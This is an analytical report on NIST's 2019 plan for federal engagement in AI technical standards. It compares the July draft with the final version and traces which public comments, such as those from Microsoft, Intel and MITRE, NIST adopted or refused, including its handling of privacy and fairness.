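NIST published its draft plan on July 2, 2019, and submitted the final version on August 9. The two versions have the same structure and share most of their text. Both cover nine areas for AI standards:

- concepts and terminology
- data and knowledge
- human interaction
- metrics
- networking
- performance testing and reporting
- safety
- risk management
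- trustworthiness

In the final plan, NIST marked every area except trustworthiness as having some standards available. It judged that work on AI safety, risk management, explainability and security was at a formative stage and particularly needed research.

Both versions describe four levels at which an agency can take part in standards work. Monitoring means following a project. Participating means contributing to it, for instance by commenting on drafts or observing a committee. Influencing means building relationships with the key players and offering them expertise. Leading means convening committees, editing standards or serving on the board of a standards body. NIST did not say which level suited which standards body.

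The four recommendations also stayed the same:

1. Improve knowledge, leadership and coordination on AI standards among agencies, partly by appointing a coordinator.
2. Promote research on how to build trustworthiness into standards and related tools.
3. Expand partnerships between government and the private sector.
4. Engage internationally to advance AI standards that serve American economic and security needs.

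NIST also added an executive summary, for which the draft had only a placeholder. In the summary, NIST wrote that American leadership in AI "depends upon" an active federal role in standards, but in the body of the plan it wrote only that leadership "will benefit from" one. The mismatch may reflect how quickly NIST had to finish.

### The comments on the draft

Federal agencies commented on the draft before the public saw it, according to NIST's *Draft for Public Review* (2019). The public had 17 days to respond, until July 19. NIST planned to send the final text for clearance 11 days later, on July 30.

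NIST numbered the lines of the draft and supplied a form, the *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). Commenters who used it had to identify the line they wanted to change, give a reason and propose replacement text. Not everyone used the form, but because of it many requests can be checked against the final plan sentence by sentence, which makes this round much better evidence of influence than the first. The form also favored people who were used to editing official documents.

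NIST's list of respondents, *Public Comments* (2019), has 43 entries, 28 of them dated July 19. Companies and trade associations again sent more than half of the comments. Seven came from federal agencies or their employees, compared with two of the 97 in the first round. The Center for Democracy & Technology and EPIC, which had raised civil liberties and privacy in the first round, are not on the list.

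The table shows some of the more important changes between the two versions.

| Subject | July draft | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of trustworthy AI | accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety, privacy | accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability |
| Who decides which risks to accept | system owners | system owners and users, within existing regulations and policies |
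| Title of the table on ethics, governance and privacy | "Additional AI-related Standards to Inform Policy Decisions" | "Non-technical standards to inform policy decisions" |
| Which standards bodies deserve priority | no statement | none singled out |

### Requests that NIST adopted

Several of Microsoft's requests appear in the final plan almost word for word. Microsoft (2019) thought the draft's definition of a standard implied that only ISO and IEC documents counted. It asked NIST to say that many types of industry organizations develop standards, with "a broad spectrum of formality, structure and approach". NIST added the sentence but left out the word "industry" and Microsoft's assurance that all these organizations produce consensus standards.

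Microsoft also pointed out that existing standards for IT governance (how an organization directs and oversees its technology) apply equally to AI, and asked NIST to mark governance standards as available. NIST did so and added that new work "should not ignore the existing applicable standards".

A third request concerned ethics. In its July comment, Microsoft argued that engineers who write technical standards should not be expected to settle legal, ethical and societal questions, which belong to "specialists trained in law and ethics". NIST added a sentence to that effect to the final plan, using the same phrase. Microsoft's Jason Matusow had made a similar argument at the May workshop, but the July comment is much stronger evidence that the company influenced the text. However, NIST left out the point about engineers and continued to recommend that standards efforts include ethicists and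 lawyers, so the specialists could do their work inside the committees.

The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) proposed a sentence saying that standards should help AI systems to "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". NIST added it verbatim, as a third area in which there was "some consensus". The groups had pointed out that the idea was one of the OECD's AI principles and that several first-round commenters had used similar language. NIST may therefore have got the idea from several sources, even if it took the exact sentence from this comment.

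Ponikvar (2019), writing for a standards team at the Department of Homeland Security, noticed that the draft's practical steps for agencies included coordinating with other agencies and then deciding where and how to engage, but not choosing among the four levels of involvement. Ponikvar's proposed step, "Identify the appropriate level of engagement", is in the final plan. Ponikvar also wanted NIST to delete the appendices on how it had prepared the plan, as irrelevant to the result, but NIST kept them.

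Intel (2019) supplied much of the new language on principles and risk. The final plan includes Intel's statement that "standards flow from principles" and its advice that a first step is to reach broad consensus on a core set of AI principles. Intel had written "AI ethics principles", but NIST dropped "ethics". NIST also accepted Intel's request that descriptions of how people use AI cover the practical implications for those affected. Intel had said these people included bystanders as well as intended users.

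The clearest evidence of copying is an error that appears in both the final plan and a paragraph sent by MITRE (2019), a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. The paragraph says that an ASTM committee on autonomy in aviation was preparing guidance "to assistant technical committees", evidently meaning "to assist". MITRE may have obtained the paragraph from ASTM, and someone else could have sent it too, but NIST is very unlikely to have written it independently.

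NIST even seems to have used a comment sent three days after the deadline. On July 22, Bright (2019) of the Food and Drug Administration proposed a "clear career development and promotion path" for federal staff who work on standards. The final plan recommends such a path in the same words.

### Requests that NIST refused or met halfway

NIST was more willing to accept new wording than new commitments. ITI's *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) proposed a standards coordination board with members from all relevant agencies, in addition to the single coordinator. NIST did not adopt the board, but it accepted ITI's much smaller point that agencies may need to work on existing standards that do not fully meet their requirements.

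Day, Ashlock, Bowmaster and two colleagues at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, sent 21 comments. NIST added an IEEE project they had found missing and replaced "multi-channel", which they considered unclear, with "multi-path". But it did not adopt their suggestion to invest $100 million in recruiting and retraining federal staff. The App Association, which represents small software developers, asked in *Comments of ACT* (2019) for a federal commitment to balanced licensing of the patents that companies need to follow a standard. The final plan contains no such commitment.

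The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers asked NIST to add "fairness and accountability" to the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST added only accountability, and only to one of the final plan's four lists of these characteristics. It left out fairness even though others had also raised it. MITRE asked for fairness too, Day and colleagues asked whether standards should address it more robustly, and IBM (2019) wanted it covered whenever someone documents a use of AI.

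The final plan adds "objectivity", which NIST may have intended as a substitute for fairness, but the two are different. For example, a lender could apply one formula objectively to every applicant and still treat a group unfairly if the formula relies on data that understates that group's ability to repay.

The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers also asked NIST to delete a sentence that let system owners decide what risks to "accept, mitigate, or avoid". They objected that the sentence didn't account for the effects on other people, and that manufacturers of automated vehicles, for example, already had to follow regulations. NIST kept the sentence but added users alongside owners and limited their decisions to those within "existing regulations and policies". The change addressed the objection about regulation but not the one about other people, such as a pedestrian hit by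 an automated vehicle they neither own nor use.

Gwynne Kostin, one of the GSA commenters, defended the sentence, calling the passage on managing risk "an important caveat" because government offices tend to default to the most stringent approach. NIST had received conflicting advice, and its compromise is closer to Kostin's position.

NIST faced a similar choice over a statement that ethical considerations in standards should be tied to "the degree of risk to humans". The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers wanted to replace the statement because they thought every standards project should consider ethics from the start. SIIA (2019), a software trade association, agreed with it as written. Intel wanted to keep the link to risk but define risk more fully, by its "type, likelihood, degree, and consequence", and NIST used Intel's version.

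### Privacy and the "non-technical" standards

NIST included privacy in the July draft's main list of trustworthy characteristics and in its list of qualities to measure, but removed it from both in the final plan. None of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, ITI, MITRE, BSA or the GSA staff asked for this in their comments. IBM counted privacy among the foundations of trustworthy AI, and Intel called it "a significant component" of trustworthiness.

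Intel advised against metrics for privacy risk, which it thought would be hard to combine with measures of security and safety. That could explain why NIST dropped privacy from the list of qualities to measure but kept it on the main list.

Privacy was more likely removed to make the lists of trustworthy characteristics consistent. A footnote in the draft gave another list, which already omitted privacy and used "resiliency" instead of "robustness". Three of the four lists in the final plan match the one in that footnote, with objectivity added. An editor could have made this change without meaning to downgrade privacy, but someone still had to decide that the list without privacy was the right one.

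Privacy remains elsewhere in the plan. NIST still wrote that any standard governing personal data should include privacy considerations, and it added Intel's point that the risks depend on context. It also added that new AI standards on privacy should be consistent with NIST's Privacy Framework, much as IBM had asked. The change therefore mainly affects how the plan classifies privacy, but agencies that use the plan's definition of trustworthiness to choose what to research or measure could overlook privacy.

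The new title of the table on ethics, governance and privacy has a similar effect. Section 6(d) of the order asked for a plan on technical standards, so the label "non-technical" makes these subjects seem marginal to the assignment. The label also fits some of them badly. One of NIST's examples in the table is an ISO/IEC standard on privacy architecture, from a series on security techniques for information technology.

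The closest source for the new label is a comment by Cooke (2019) of the consulting firm Accenture. Cooke recommended a separate plan for "non-technical/qualitative measures" on societal and ethical questions. Cooke argued that because fairness has no single definition, such standards could require organizations to explain why they chose a data set and whether it suits the people they serve. Two footnotes in the final plan repeat other passages from Cooke's comment almost word for word, without attribution.

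Microsoft had also called the table unclear and warned that engineering standards could "over-reach" into ethics. But neither Cooke nor Microsoft asked for the new title. Cooke wanted the plan to do more on ethics. NIST adopted the distinction but did not create the separate plan. Instead, it recommended a smaller version of Cooke's idea, research across disciplines on how ethical considerations relate to standards, and suggested the National Science Foundation as one of the leads.

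NIST does not appear to have published reasons for any of these edits. Its comment form had no column for a response from NIST, and its list of comments gives only names and dates. In the final plan, NIST reported that companies and agencies had reviewed the draft, but did not say which requests it had accepted or why.

Some edits probably came from inside the government. NIST often named itself as the suggested lead for a task in the draft, but the final plan usually lists the Department of Commerce instead, with a footnote explaining that NIST leads the department's efforts. An outside commenter would have had little reason to request that change, but a department might make it during clearance.

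### Whether the plan met the order's three requirements

The order required the plan to cover federal priority needs, the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join, and the opportunities for and challenges to American leadership.

On priority needs, NIST mostly gave agencies criteria for setting priorities rather than the priorities themselves. It recommended favoring standards work that is open, inclusive and based on consensus, and standards that are flexible and regularly updated. It also identified some areas, such as terminology and data, as readier for standards than others, but it did not rank the nine areas by their importance to the government.

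MITRE complained that the draft's section called "What AI technical standards are needed?" did not answer that question, and that many of the recommendations were "very generic, almost philosophical". Philip Ashlock of GSA wanted "specific horizontal or vertical areas for prioritization", meaning standards that apply across industries or within one. NIST put that phrase in the final plan but did not name the areas, leaving the future coordinator to gather information about them.

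NIST was more open about its decision on standards bodies. An appendix describes the AI work of ISO and IEC, IEEE, ASTM, SAE International and several others, but the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO [standards developing organization] for priority attention". NIST added this statement after the comment round.

The plan arguably falls short because the President asked which bodies agencies should try to join, and NIST supplied examples of bodies working on AI. An agency with funds for one committee seat could not tell from the appendix where to use it. Either of two earlier suggestions would have made the plan more useful. BSA (2019), another software trade association, had asked for a roadmap for engaging with ISO, IEEE and other bodies, and the Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers had suggested listing the relevant bodies and standards for each area.

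In NIST's defense, the plan had to follow OMB Circular A-119, which lets each agency choose its own committees, and a transportation regulator and a health agency would reasonably choose different ones. NIST also argued that new standards initiatives kept appearing in a fast-moving field, so any ranking might soon have been out of date. In the first round, ITI had warned against designating particular bodies.

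The Circular is a good reason not to tell agencies which standards bodies they must join, but a weaker reason not to recommend any. NIST could have suggested bodies for different types of agency and let each agency decide. The plan follows federal policy on this point but does not fully answer the President's question.

NIST covered opportunities and challenges only in scattered passages. It warned that some governments use standards to support domestic industry, that standards can come too early or too late, and that American companies could lose out if the United States did not take part. It did not assess where the country led or lagged, although it had asked about this in its request for information.

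The government carried out at least one of the plan's more concrete recommendations by making Tabassi the AI standards coordinator, as NIST told Congress in 2022. NIST also keeps the public comments online and last updated that page in March 2025, but maintaining this record doesn't show how much it still relies on the plan.
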